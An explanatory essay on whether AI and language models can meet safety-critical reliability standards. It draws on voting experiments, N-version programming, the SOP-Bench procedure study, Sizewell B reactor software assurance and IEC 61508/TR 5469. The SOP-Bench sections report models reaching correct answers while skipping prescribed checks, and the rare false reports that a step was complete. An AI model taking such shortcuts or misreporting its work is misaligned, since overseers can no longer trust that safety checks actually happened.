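A run of 1,048,575 correct decisions is far more evidence than any of the tests in the previous section produced. If the decisions are treated as independent trials, the run supports 95% confidence that fewer than about one step in 350,000 goes wrong. For a vote that is right 99.9% of the time and k = 3, the formula gives an error rate of about one in a billion. That rate is nearly 3,000 times lower than the run alone can support, so it depends on the formula's assumptions.

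### When the votes agree on a wrong answer

This method assumes that somebody has already divided the task into steps. That would be a serious limitation in research or business planning, but a fixed procedure comes with its steps written down.

The formula also requires the right answer to be the most likely one at every step. If a model gets a step right only 40% of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer, voting lowers the chance of a right answer to 23% with k = 3 and to less than 2% with k = 10. One such step among the million would probably make the whole run fail.

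Finally, errors in the votes must be independent. Meyerson and colleagues checked this by running gpt-4.1-mini twice on 10,000 randomly chosen steps, and the model got no step wrong both times. But at an error rate of about one in a thousand, each run would have contained only around ten errors, so the check could easily miss a rare step that the model consistently gets wrong.

Step 10,241 of the full run was such a step. It took 18 votes to settle, so at least eight of them must have been wrong. If errors were independent and occurred once in a thousand votes, the chance of this anywhere in a million steps would be less than one in a trillion. In the wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues print, the model read a list of disks from the wrong end, mistook the bottom disk of a peg for the top one, and made an illegal move. Some samples wrote the moved disk at one end of the new list and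 some at the other. Because MAKER compares whole answers, this split the wrong votes between two candidates and helped the right answer pull ahead. A few lines of code that checked whether a move was legal would have rejected both wrong answers without a vote.

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) reports a task with many more such steps, the Checker Jumping puzzle, in which two rows of counters must swap places. The prompt supplied the strategy. Like MAKER, the baseline system made one call per step and voted until one answer led by three, but it did not discard suspicious answers. With the model o4-mini, it solved 76% of puzzles with 11 counters a side, 16% with 12, and none with 13, although the 13-counter puzzle takes only 195 moves.

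The model handled most of those moves reliably, but its error rate was above 50% on a few hard ones. On those, voting produced the same wrong answer however many votes the system collected. In the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, by contrast, o4-mini's error rate never exceeded 8% on any step. MAKER's record is therefore partly due to the choice of puzzle.

LEAD, Pushkin and Abbé's proposed remedy, first takes a round of votes and accepts a unanimous answer. If the votes differ, it prompts the model to write out the next eight steps, starting both from the current position and from the one before it. It then tallies the answers that these longer outputs give for the disputed step. A model that fails when it starts at a hard step may get that step right when it starts from an easier one. LEAD raised o4-mini's success rate to 100%, 56% and 76% on the three puzzle sizes. For the largest,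 it used about 7 million tokens per puzzle, 15 times as many as with a single call per step.

LEAD's weak point is that it only resolves disagreements between votes, so it misses an error that every vote shares. With 17 counters a side, GPT-5.2 often gave the same wrong answer in all 17 of the first votes. Pushkin and Abbé had to raise the number of votes to 70 before at least one differed often enough.

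The models' errors were usually in copying the board. o4-mini would drop one counter from a long row of the same colour, and GPT-5.2 would add one. When Pushkin and Abbé tested the two halves of a step separately, o4-mini was better at choosing the move than at writing down the result. They doubt that discarding suspicious answers would catch errors the model makes confidently. It probably would catch these copying errors, since code can check the number of counters, as MAKER's code did with the disks. But such a check works only when a wrong answer breaks a rule that is easy to test. It would miss the error if a model treated a missing pressure reading as low in step 2 of the valve rule, because the answer would still be well formed.

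### Programs that failed together

Long before language models existed, engineers asked whether separate attempts at the same task fail independently. In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification, and the system runs all the programs and uses the majority output. If the programs fail independently, two of them will rarely fail on the same input.

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, and told them not to discuss the work with each other. Every program had to pass 200 test cases before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random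 cases and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program.

Of the 27 programs, 23 gave correct results more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would imply about 126 cases in which two or more failed together. There were 1,255, including two in which eight programs failed at once.

The programs shared mistakes because their programmers had misunderstood the same things. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives the same result in exact arithmetic but not with the limited precision of the task. More than one programmer tested whether three points lay on a straight line by checking for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also counts. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which an earlier project had debugged. They cautioned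 that their result might not extend to other programs, and that N-version programming could still be useful if engineers allowed for shared failures when calculating its reliability.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems instead of students. They had five coding tools, running 23 models, write programs to the same specification in three languages, and 48 of the programs passed the entry test. Independent failures would have produced about 115 joint failures per million cases, but 429 occurred. Many of the programs, in all three languages, drew the wrong circle around three points.

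Majority voting among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million. Much of that drop is due to one very bad program, which accounts for more than half of the 387. Without it, the average for a single program is about 173. Voting easily removes a mistake that only one program makes, but when two of the three programs had the circle error, the trio failed 419 times, about as often as one of them alone.

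All of MAKER's votes came from one model with one prompt, which seems to make shared errors more likely than among 27 people. Pushkin and Abbé found that different models had trouble with different steps of Checker Jumping, so mixing models might help. But the benefit depends on the task. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) found correlations between 0.53 and 0.69 in the errors three models made on the same questions. When the DeepSeek model was wrong, the Llama model was also wrong 77% of the time.

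Testing can establish whether errors are independent when the required reliability is moderate. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* argues that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the error rates required for catastrophic failure conditions. The valve's designer would have to run hundreds of millions of trials before using the voting formula to claim one error in 96 million, and those trials would measure the error rate directly.

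Voting is more useful for flagging possible errors than for proving an answer correct. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that ran two different programs and turned the signals red if their results differed. Similarly, a valve controller could open the valve whenever the votes were split. This design would work even if the majority were wrong, as long as at least one vote differed, but it would cause more unnecessary trips. It would still miss the 17 identical wrong answers from GPT-5.2.

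### Releasing one step at a time

Written workplace procedures require people to look things up, use other systems and choose between branches, whereas the Tower of Hanoi has two rules and no outside equipment. In *One Step at a Time*, Schabert and Peters (2026) tested language models on SOP-Bench, a collection of workplace tasks based on standard operating procedures that human experts wrote for businesses. The tasks include classifying dangerous goods, inspecting aircraft and vetting business customers. The models use simulated tools that return prepared results.

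Schabert and Peters compared two ways of giving a model the same written procedure. In one, the model received the whole procedure in its prompt and worked through it alone. In the other, a server released one instruction at a time and waited for the model to report what it had done before releasing the next, so the model could not look ahead. The full study covered 15,475 trials in 13 domains with four models: the small Ministral 3 8B, the large DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM 5, and Kimi K2.5, the most capable of the four.

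The researchers counted a run as adherent if the model called at least half of the tools the procedure required. They called a correct answer from an adherent run "grounded". The first figure in each table cell is for runs with the whole procedure in the prompt, and the second is for runs given one step at a time. The middle column covers a single domain, know_your_business, with 90 tasks for each combination of model and method.

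| Model | Adherent runs | Correct business-vetting answers from non-adherent runs | Grounded correct answers, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 76% → 95% | 44% → 8% | 61.0% → 67.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86% → 97% | 49% → 0% | 78.6% → 79.0% |
| GLM 5 | 92% → 99% | 31% → 0% | 84.8% → 82.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95% → 99% | 48% → 0% | 85.5% → 83.8% |

Adherence rose for every model. Only the smallest model clearly improved in grounded accuracy, which suggests that it had mainly struggled to work out the next step from a long document. The larger models also became more consistent on procedures without branches. GLM 5 had used six different tool sequences to classify dangerous goods, but used only one when the server was in control.

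Requiring only half the expected tools is a lenient test, and a stricter one changes the result. When Schabert and Peters required every expected tool, adherence was lower with step-by-step delivery than with the full prompt, at 84% versus 87% for GLM 5 and 83% versus 89% for Kimi K2.5. They do not consider this a fair test either, because SOP-Bench doesn't list which tools each task needs. When they inferred the list from successful runs, the results favored whichever delivery method those runs had used. The study therefore doesn't establish whether the server made complete execution more or less common for the two strongest models.

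Even a run that called every tool might not have followed the procedure. The measure does not cover the order of the calls, the values the model passed to each tool, or whether the model used the results. It also includes no penalty for calling a tool that is not in the procedure.

The server moves to the next step when the model reports that the current one is complete, even if the model has not done the work. Such false reports were rare in the trials, but a safety engineer would have the server check the tool's log, or a sensor on the equipment, before releasing the next step.

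Releasing one step at a time also hurt performance where a procedure branched. Averaged over the four models, grounded accuracy fell by about 22 percentage points in video classification and by 14 in one version of a task on detecting referral fraud. Schabert and Peters attribute the losses to the model's inability to look ahead. In a customer-service procedure, the order of the steps led models to mark cases as escalated before considering whether they were resolved. A model that sees the full text can sometimes work around a badly written step, but one that sees each step alone will carry it out as written, so the fault recurs like any other systematic failure. The step records made the customer-service fault easy to find, and after it was corrected, the server's disadvantage in the pilot runs shrank from 14 points to 4.

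### Right answers that skipped the checks

When the prompt contained the whole procedure, 31% to 49% of each model's correct answers in the business-vetting domain came from runs that skipped most or all of the prescribed checks. Schabert and Peters say in their introduction that the model used none of the checking tools in these runs, but their measure counts any run that used fewer than half.

An ordinary accuracy test would have given the model a higher score for skipping the checks. DeepSeek V3.2 answered 73 of the 90 business-vetting tasks correctly with the full prompt, but only 35 when the server made it follow the steps. Almost all of the difference came from answers it had reached without the checks. The same thing happened in a warehouse task, which the researchers excluded from the main results because a simulated barcode tool was faulty. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 57% with the full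 prompt, by reading a column in the input data instead of relying on the tool, and 45% when it followed the procedure.

A shortcut that works is an improvement if someone wants only the answer, but it is a failure if it skips a check for a rare danger, because the answer is nearly always the same whether or not anyone checks. For example, a component that never reads the pressure transmitters and always commands the valve to stay shut will fail every time the pressure rises. Yet with ten scans a second and one demand every ten years, it gives the right result on all but a tiny fraction of some three billion scans. Its accuracy score reflects how rarely the vessel is in danger and does not measure how well the component protects it.

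A technician must test that a cable is dead before touching it. If isolation fails once in a thousand times, a technician who skips the test and assumes the cable is dead will be right 99.9% of the time, but the test is meant to catch the other 0.1%. Being right without testing also gives no evidence that anyone would have noticed a live cable. A safety case that relies on the test therefore has to show that the test took place and that its result determined what happened next.

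Records of the steps actually taken supply some of that evidence, and in this respect Schabert and Peters's system improves on a long prompt that yields only a final answer. Its results still fall far short of what a safety function requires. With the server in control, Kimi K2.5, the best of the four models with the full prompt, failed to produce a grounded correct answer in about 16% of tasks. Even SIL 1 requires a failure rate below 10% of demands. The comparison is only rough, because office tasks with branching rules differ from control logic.

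### What remains probabilistic under outside control

Ordinary code can guarantee much of the sequence by presenting the steps in order, limiting the tools the model can use, rejecting malformed answers and stopping after the last step. Engineers can verify that code in the usual way. But the model still produces the content of each step, so *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) classes MAKER's voting as "stochastic redundancy", which makes a correct result more likely but does not guarantee it.

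For the pressure vessel, the code might read the three transmitters every tenth of a second, pass the readings to the model one step at a time, and accept only "high" or "not high" in step 2. Whether the model treated a missing reading as high would still be a matter of probability. If the model also kept the stored trip, as MAKER's model kept the position of the disks, one wrong value would carry over into every later scan until something corrected it.

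Voting also makes timing uncertain, because a vote that continues until one answer leads by k has no fixed length. Step 10,241 needed 18 votes, while most steps needed three. Each answer takes time to generate. One of the shortest in the million-step run had 256 tokens, and generating five answers of that length in a tenth of a second would require 12,800 tokens a second, even if all the votes for a step ran in parallel. The code would need a deadline, after which it opened the valve whether or not the vote had finished.

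Engineers can leave less to chance by moving more of the work from the model into code. Code can store the trip, decide which branch applies, confirm from a sensor that an action took place, and compare a reading with 2.6 bar in a single line. A model might still be useful for a step with no single correct result, such as interpreting a technician's handwritten note, but such a step is not part of a fixed procedure. Every step in the valve rule can move into code, so the model is not needed while the plant is running, though it might have helped to write the program.

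## A reactor protection system whose software could not be proved correct

Engineers who replace a language model with ordinary code must still ask how reliable they can show that code to be. British engineers and regulators argued over this question in the early 1990s at Sizewell B, a nuclear power station on the east coast of England, where a computer was to shut down the reactor in an emergency. Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield (1998) describe the argument in *The use of computers in safety-critical applications*. They were close to the argument because their official study group included an engineer from Nuclear Electric, the station's owner, and an observer from the nuclear inspectorate.

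### Two ways to shut down the reactor

The primary protection system had to detect a dangerous condition, trip the reactor (stop the chain reaction) and hold it in a safe state. According to Wilson's *Writing software to control Sizewell B Nuclear Power Station*, it monitored variables including the neutron flux, the positions of the control rods, and a calculated margin to the point where steam would blanket the fuel and keep water from cooling it. Westinghouse supplied the system with four channels, any two of which could trip the reactor. All four ran identical copies of the software, so a single mistake in the program could make them all fail together (a common-cause failure).

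A secondary protection system had four channels and the same voting rule, but its logic ran on fixed circuits instead of computers. The safety case required a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 10⁻³ from the primary system and a stricter 10⁻⁴ from the simpler secondary system. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives the same two targets. The 10⁻³ target covered only failures to trip the reactor and keep it safe, and unnecessary trips had a separate limit.

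The primary system's figure was modest by the industry's standards. British practice allowed a claim of up to 10⁻⁵ for a set of identical channels. In 1991 the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, then the regulator, judged that it could credit software in a safety system with 10⁻⁴ at best, and only if the developer met every part of a "special case procedure" for equipment that the usual methods cannot justify. It thought the evidence needed for 10⁻⁵ would be impractical to obtain, partly because formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that a program meets its specification, were not yet ready for industrial use. According to Hansard's *Sizewell B*, a minister told Parliament the same year that the inspectorate would not consent to the software's operation until Nuclear Electric had made an acceptable safety case. The assessors eventually credited a figure of 10⁻³, which was ten times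 less demanding than the inspectorate's limit.

The plant could tolerate this because it had other protection. Littlewood and colleagues say that with this kind of redundancy, the overall risk can stay almost the same over a range of reliabilities for any one system. If the two protection systems failed independently, both would fail on about one demand in ten million, but the study group did not want safety cases to depend on multiplying the two failure probabilities. It considered claims of complete independence between two software systems unbelievable and suggested, as a rule of thumb, that a second program improves reliability by little more than a factor of ten. A hard-wired backup is easier to defend because it can be simple enough for assessors to rule out some kinds of design fault.

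### How the assessors examined the software

Westinghouse's engineers worked from a specification in structured English, with logic diagrams to remove ambiguity, and wrote most of the program in PL/M-86, a language for Intel processors. The specification described a fixed procedure. In principle someone could have proved that the program always followed it, but the study group says that even fairly simple safety properties were very difficult to prove.

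Testing could not cover every case either. Engineers can usually assume that a bridge that carries 10 tonnes will also carry 8, but a program that handles one set of readings correctly may fail on a nearly identical set. Littlewood and colleagues give the example of a program that reads 50 sensors, each on a 100-point scale. It has 10¹⁰⁰ possible inputs, and testing them all at one per second would take about 10⁹² years.

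The inspectorate's procedure therefore called for several lines of argument, or "legs", based on different evidence. One concerned how well the supplier had built the software, and another consisted of checks by people independent of the supplier. The owner's assessment took about as much effort as the development. Kuball (2024), in slides from EDF Energy, still describes legs for "production excellence" and independent confidence building.

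*The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell 'B' Primary Protection System* (Ward, 1993) describes one of the checks. Static analysis examines a program without running it, for example by comparing what each routine computes with its specification. The tools of the time accepted only some language features, so analysts often had to translate the code first, which could introduce mistakes. The tools also handled concurrent processes poorly. Even a correct program can go wrong if the compiler mistranslates it into machine code, and Ward cites work at Nuclear Electric on showing that the memory chips' contents matched the source code.

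The owner also tested the system by running it. *Dynamic testing of the primary protection system [at Sizewell B]* (Tooley and Stokes, 1992) describes a test programme on a representative set of the equipment, using a test rig from Rolls-Royce and Associates. Each test averaged about five minutes.

The assessors and the regulator agreed that the development process, the analysis and these tests showed the software was good enough for a PFD of 10⁻³. Other specialists wanted the PFD calculated directly from another kind of test, in which a simulator would generate random demands with the same mix as in real operation. They wanted more confidence in the same figure, not a lower one. According to Littlewood and colleagues, there was no objective basis for deciding whether that extra confidence was necessary. The study group recommended that safety cases for reactor protection include a measurement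 of software reliability.

### What failure-free tests can show

Suppose that the software fails on a fraction p of demands and that testers draw n demands at random from the real mix. If the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 99% confidence that the PFD is no higher than p, testers need n to be large enough that software exactly at the limit would pass them all only 1% of the time:

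(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.01, so n = ln(0.01) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 4.6 / p

For a PFD of 0.001, that is about 4,600 demands. If one test fails, the testers must also count the ways in which software at the limit could produce exactly one failure:

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.01

The answer rises to about 6,600. The running times below assume five minutes a test, day and night, on a single rig.

| PFD to be shown at 99% confidence | Demands with no failures | Running time | Demands if one fails |
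|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 460 | 1.6 days | 660 |
| 10⁻³ | 4,600 | 16 days | 6,600 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 46,000 | 160 days | 66,000 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 460,000 | 4.4 years | 660,000 |

Sixteen days of machine time does not seem much for a nuclear power station, and the people who wanted the extra tests had a good case. However, preparing the tests is harder than running them, because someone has to build a realistic simulator and know the correct result of every test. Support for such testing has since grown. When Britain's nuclear regulator, now the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), reviewed a later reactor design, the UK EPR, the independent checks on its protection system included statistical testing alongside static analysis. Kuball also lists statistical testing among the ways of building confidence.

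The 6,600 in the last column applies only if nobody changes the software after the failure. If one of the original 4,600 demands fails, confidence that the probability of failure per demand is below 10⁻³ drops from 99% to about 94%, and another 2,000 demands without a failure would restore it. But the failure also reveals a systematic fault. A regulator is unlikely to let a reactor run with a known systematic fault, so the developer has to repair it.

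The repair produces a different program. Littlewood and colleagues say that engineers can sometimes show that a change affects nothing else, but that in many cases the only safe course is to treat the changed program as new. They recall a change to American telephone switches that seemed too small to need testing but contained a fault that stopped long-distance calls on the East Coast for several hours. At the Darlington nuclear station in Canada, the operator could not change the protection software after commissioning because nobody could show that changes would do no harm.

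After a repair, testers therefore have to start again with 4,600 new demands, because the developer knew which demand had failed when making the repair. Retraining a neural network also restarts the count, because it may change every weight, leaving no unchanged part of the program to which the old results still apply.

### The mix of demands

These calculations also assume that the test demands match the operational profile. Suppose the software always fails on one type of demand, which makes up one in 100,000 of the simulator's demands but one in 100 of the plant's. The software would still have a 95% chance of passing all 4,600 tests, even though its true PFD is ten times the target.

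A profile can also become wrong when someone reuses the software. Littlewood and colleagues mention the Ariane 5 rocket, which failed because software from Ariane 4 encountered launch conditions that its designers had not planned for. The software's years of good service on Ariane 4 were no evidence of how it would behave in those conditions.

Reactor protection is a favourable case for testing because demands are rare, engineers have studied the possible faults for decades, and the system can return to the same starting state between demands. It is much less certain what inputs an AI component will receive if it reads free text or camera images. The component might pass 4,600 tests and still fail often in service because people phrase their requests differently than in the tests or because the light changes.

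### A billion hours

The same arithmetic applies to limits on failures per hour. Aviation requires catastrophic failures to occur no more than on the order of once in a billion hours. Showing at 99% confidence that a component meets a limit of one failure in a billion hours takes about 4.6 billion failure-free hours, or some 525,000 years.

In the 1993 version of their argument, Butler and Finelli considered the possible ways round this and found that none worked. Testing 1,000 copies in parallel would still take 525 years. Reliability growth models, which extrapolate from how quickly failures become rarer as developers remove bugs, need far too much testing to support such a figure. Combining several less reliable programs doesn't help, because nobody can test whether they fail independently at such low failure rates.

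Littlewood and Strigini reached much the same limit in 1993 by a different route. If an assessor starts with no opinion about the failure rate and then sees t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If an assessor starts with no opinion about the software's reliability, then after 1,000 hours without failure the chance of another 1,000 is only one half, and the chance of another million is about one in 1,000. To be confident of a million hours after a 1,000-hour test, the assessor must have been nearly that confident before the test, based on other evidence.

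Software may still achieve such reliability. Some aircraft software has run for years in hundreds of aircraft without failing, and by 1991 the computers in the protection systems of Canada's CANDU reactors had accumulated 288 computer-years with no unsafe failures. In the conventional parts of those systems, about one failure in four was potentially dangerous. But a new system has no such record when the decision to operate it is made. A developer's good record with earlier systems is stronger evidence for its methods than for the reliability of its next program.

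### Adding other evidence, and doubting the tests

The assessors at Sizewell B did not start with no opinion, since they had the analysis and the development records. Bayesian statistics can take such evidence into account. An assessor first writes down a probability distribution for the unknown PFD, and the test results then update it. One of the distributions that Salako and Zhao use gives 63% confidence, before any test, that the PFD is below 10⁻⁴. After n independent tests without a failure, the remaining doubt is

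P(PFD > 10⁻⁴) = (1 − 10⁻⁴)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁺ⁿ

The earlier evidence therefore counts as much as 10,000 failure-free demands, and the number of tests needed for 99% confidence falls from 46,000 to about 36,000. The mathematics does not help decide whether reviews and static analysis deserve that much weight. Research for ONR concluded that no single method is enough to estimate software reliability accurately.

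The tests also may not be independent. The simulator might keep generating easy demands, or the test rig might record failures as successes. Successive tests would then give the same result for reasons unrelated to the software's quality. Salako and Zhao describe this dependence with a parameter λ, the probability that one failure is followed by another. At λ = 1 every test in a run gives the same result, so a million tests provide no more information than one.

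A simplified example shows what a little doubt can do. Suppose an assessor wants a PFD below 10⁻⁴ and considers three possibilities:

- a 90% chance that the PFD is 10⁻⁵ and the tests are independent
- a 5% chance that the PFD is 10⁻³ and the tests are independent
- a 5% chance that the PFD is 10⁻³ and all the tests in a run give the same result

| Tests without a failure | Confidence that the PFD is below 10⁻⁴ |
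|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 5,000 | 94% |
| 50,000 | 92% |
| 500,000 | 11% |

The early tests make the combination of poor software and sound tests very unlikely, so confidence rises. But even good software, with a PFD of 10⁻⁵, has less than a 1% chance of passing 500,000 independent tests. A faulty rig would produce that result almost every time, so it becomes the better explanation. Salako and Zhao prove more generally that if the assessor allows any chance of positive dependence, and assigns it in the most pessimistic way consistent with the assessor's other beliefs, confidence rises, peaks and then falls towards zero. Allowing for negative dependence, where a failure makes the next failure less likely, has no noticeable effect.

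This is a worst case, and real assessors would check the rig long before test 500,000. It also means that a record with no failures can sometimes give less confidence than a record with some, as Salako and Zhao (2022) find in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*. In the example, a single isolated failure would prove that the tests don't all give the same result. Usually, though, each extra failure greatly increases the testing required. Salako and Zhao also find that an assessor who starts with too little confidence should not begin testing, since even good results will eventually reduce confidence in the system.

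Confidence stays much higher if the assessor has some reason to think that the software contains no faults. If half of the 90% confidence in the example is belief that the program is perfect, confidence after 500,000 clean tests is still about 90%, because only perfect software can be expected to pass any number of independent tests. Salako and Zhao report preliminary results consistent with this. Static analysis or a proof can provide such a reason for a short program, but it is hard to see what could do so for a neural network that has no complete specification to compare it with.

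### What nuclear regulators say about AI

In 1998, Littlewood and colleagues advised against using neural networks in high-integrity systems, because the networks can behave unpredictably and engineers cannot readily validate their recommendations. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), by the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC), says, "Currently no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component". It adds that testing alone cannot give significant assurance of safety for most AI systems, because they have too many internal states.

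Taken literally, this is too strong. The calculation that gives 4,600 demands does not depend on how many internal states a program has, or on whether it is a program at all. If engineers froze a small network, gave it the readings of a reactor protection system and tested it on representative demands, the result would be as valid as it would be for PL/M code. The regulators' other concerns are better founded: conditions in use may differ from the training data, and changes to a model over time can quickly make earlier test results obsolete.

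The inspectorate held at the time that no predictive analysis could show that software met a numerical target, but it still accepted a failure probability of 10⁻³ for Sizewell B after examining how people had specified, written and checked the program. A neural network provides little evidence of that kind, and static analysis of the program that runs it would reveal little about the weights. The safety argument would have to rely mostly on statistical testing, which CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC say is not enough for that role.

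The paper instead proposes obtaining the necessary integrity from the architecture around the AI component. Conventional systems could limit the component's inputs and outputs. If every output it can produce is safe, its failure probability matters much less. Where that is impossible, an independent and sufficiently reliable system should handle the consequences of failure. The paper also recommends the simplest technology that will do the job and warns that AI may needlessly complicate a straightforward system.

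The paper sorts uses of AI by how serious a failure would be and how much the AI does without people. If a failure could seriously affect safety but someone can check the output first, as when AI helps to design or maintain a safety system, the regulators ask for a robust verification process. For other uses, such as an AI-optimised control or protection algorithm, there may be no time to check. The regulators say such a component must either work properly or be backed up by more robust systems, and that in some applications the consequences of failure would be so severe that justifying AI would be "very challenging". They allow that better verification methods could change this.

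The regulators are more relaxed about AI where its failure would do little harm and its use improves safety, such as when it takes over work in a glove box (a sealed cabinet for handling radioactive material) and reduces workers' radiation dose. But AI outside a protection system can still place too many demands on it, as the energy optimiser did with the pressure vessel's valve. In the regulators' example, AI analyses the turbine's maintenance records and recommends less maintenance, so the turbine trips more often and the reactor trips with it.

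Human checks may also miss the AI's errors. Reactor operators can memorise the logic of conventional circuits and recognise when one misbehaves, but they can't do this with a network whose workings are opaque. They may also stop checking the AI if it is usually right.

The joint paper is not formal guidance, and if one of the three regulators accepted a use of AI, the other two would not be bound by that decision. The regulators do not expect agreed nuclear standards for AI in the near future. They suggest starting from the existing standards and analyzing the gaps. The American regulator, the NRC, announced its sixth AI workshop as a chance to "continue the dialogue around regulatory and technical considerations".

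## How IEC 61508 and its companion documents classify AI

The nuclear regulators suggested starting from existing standards and looking for gaps. A joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the IEC has done this for IEC 61508. The result, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), is a technical report, usually called TR 5469, that offers advice but sets no requirements. It was needed because mature functional safety standards either do not address AI or forbid it. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) is an identical edition.

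### AI in the general standard

Part 3 of IEC 61508, which covers software, has tables that grade techniques for each SIL. The table for software architecture lists "Artificial intelligence – fault correction". By most accounts, the 2010 edition marks it as not recommended from SIL 2 upwards.

Read literally, the entry covers only AI that corrects faults, not all AI. It is listed among techniques that help software cope with faults while it runs, such as retrying a failed operation. It would cover an AI component that estimated the reading of a failed pressure transmitter. It would not cover a neural network that decided whether to open the valve, because that network would not obviously be correcting a fault. The software standard in *Railway Applications* has a broader entry in its own table, "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning", but its working group plans an amendment with examples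 of uses that are not safety-critical.

The network would still have to meet the rest of Part 3, which assumes that people can inspect the software. In ordinary code, engineers can check a single measure on its own, such as the line that treats a missing reading as high. In a trained network, the training data take the place of the specification. If developers add examples of missing readings, training may also change how the network responds to valid readings, and nobody can check the two effects separately.

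IEC released a committee draft of the standard's third edition in 2022. In *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published*, Ladkin (2022) expected parts of it to make some people "very unhappy". IEC put a later draft of Part 3 to a vote between February and May 2025 and registered the final text on 1 June 2026. The final vote closes on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026), and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The 2010 edition applies until the new one is published.

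The list of changes to Part 3 does not mention AI, but it includes a separate annex on "data driven systems". That phrase could cover trained models, though the closest annex in the 2025 draft concerned systems that engineers configure with application data, an older and simpler practice. According to TR 5469, the entry on AI fault correction is also under review.

### Usage levels and technology classes

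TR 5469 classifies an AI component by its role in the system, which determines its usage level, and by how far existing standards can deal with it. The table gives examples of the usage levels for the pressure vessel.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, with automated decisions possible | Reads the transmitters and commands the valve |
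| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, without automated decisions | Reports that a transmitter seems to be drifting |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | Drafts the valve logic |
| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that cannot decide automatically | Drafts the software for a pressure display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | Adjusts the feed rate and so changes how often the valve must open |
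| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it, because of segregation and control | Writes energy reports on a separate computer |

The technology class depends on what developers can demonstrate. In Class I, they can develop and review the component under existing functional safety standards. In Class II, those standards are not enough, but developers can identify additional methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction. In Class III, they can't satisfy the required properties even with additional methods.

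A component may contain parts from different classes. The software libraries that multiply a network's matrices are ordinary code and can be Class I, while the trained network that uses them is more likely to be Class II or III.

At Level D, existing standards apply whatever the component's class. At the other levels, a Class I component follows existing standards, while a Class II component needs an "appropriate set of requirements" based on those standards and on the additional methods. For Class III, ISO and IEC knew of no suitable set when they published the scheme. Outside Level D, training must finish before the component enters service, so the scheme does not cover a Level C energy optimiser that keeps learning from the plant.

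Engineers can improve a component's classification by changing the design. If they separate the hazard from the AI's influence, they can move the component from Level A1 to Level C. If they can analyse and verify what a network has learned, they may be able to treat it as Class I.

The scheme gives the least guidance for Class II, where guidance is most needed. The table uses the same phrase, "appropriate set of requirements", for all five levels from A1 to C. Neither classification takes account of the SIL, so the table's entries are the same for a SIL 1 function and a SIL 4 function. ISO and IEC present the table only as an example of a classification scheme.

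Developers find the requirements for Class II by dividing the system's operation into three stages: acquiring data, learning from them and producing outputs. They list the properties the system needs at each stage, such as robustness to small changes in the input. They then choose methods that address each property and set criteria for accepting the results.

TR 5469 applies this classification to a warehouse robot that stops when something gets too close. Cameras send images to a neural network, which estimates the distance to each point. Conventional software turns the distances into a three-dimensional view, checks for an intrusion and stops the motor if it finds one. The network is at Level A1, and ISO and IEC place it in Class II because they can name methods for every required property.

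The criteria include indicators of the network's performance for pixels, images, sequences and data sets, but no thresholds. For deciding when verification is complete, they list test plans, "predetermined stopping criteria" and an analysis of the process. An assessor could confirm that the developers had done all this without learning whether the robot stops often enough. Class II requires methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction, but the example shows only that relevant methods exist.

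### Four components classified

The entries for the following four components are one reading of the definitions in TR 5469, which does not classify these components itself. The optimiser's level instead follows TR 5469's example of an AI technique that changes the demand rate.

| Component | Usage level | Class | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, fully verified network in a trip function | A1 | I, or II if the verification is incomplete | Existing standards, with additional methods for Class II |
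| Language model that decides on a shutdown | A1 | III | No suitable requirements known |
| Language model that summarises alarms | A2 or C | III | No suitable requirements known |
| Learned optimiser behind a conventional interlock | C | II or III | Additional methods for Class II; none known for Class III |

The plant could simply run the valve rule as a program, but if it used a network instead, the network could be tested on every possible input. If each transmitter reports a pressure from 0 to 10 bar in steps of 0.1 bar, or gives no valid reading, it has 102 possible outputs. With three transmitters, the reset key on or off, and the trip set or clear, there are 102³ × 2 × 2, or about 4.2 million, possible inputs. A program could compare a frozen network with the five-step rule on all of them. This would be better evidence than most conventional software has, although a strict assessor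 might still choose Class II because the network's development did not follow Part 3.

The language model in control of a shutdown is harder to place in Class II than the network in the warehouse robot. The robot's developers choose and label their training images, so they can compare them with the hazards they have identified. A plant that buys a general language model can't do this, because its supplier chose the training data for other purposes. The plant could still test the model statistically, but those tests alone would not provide evidence for most of the required properties.

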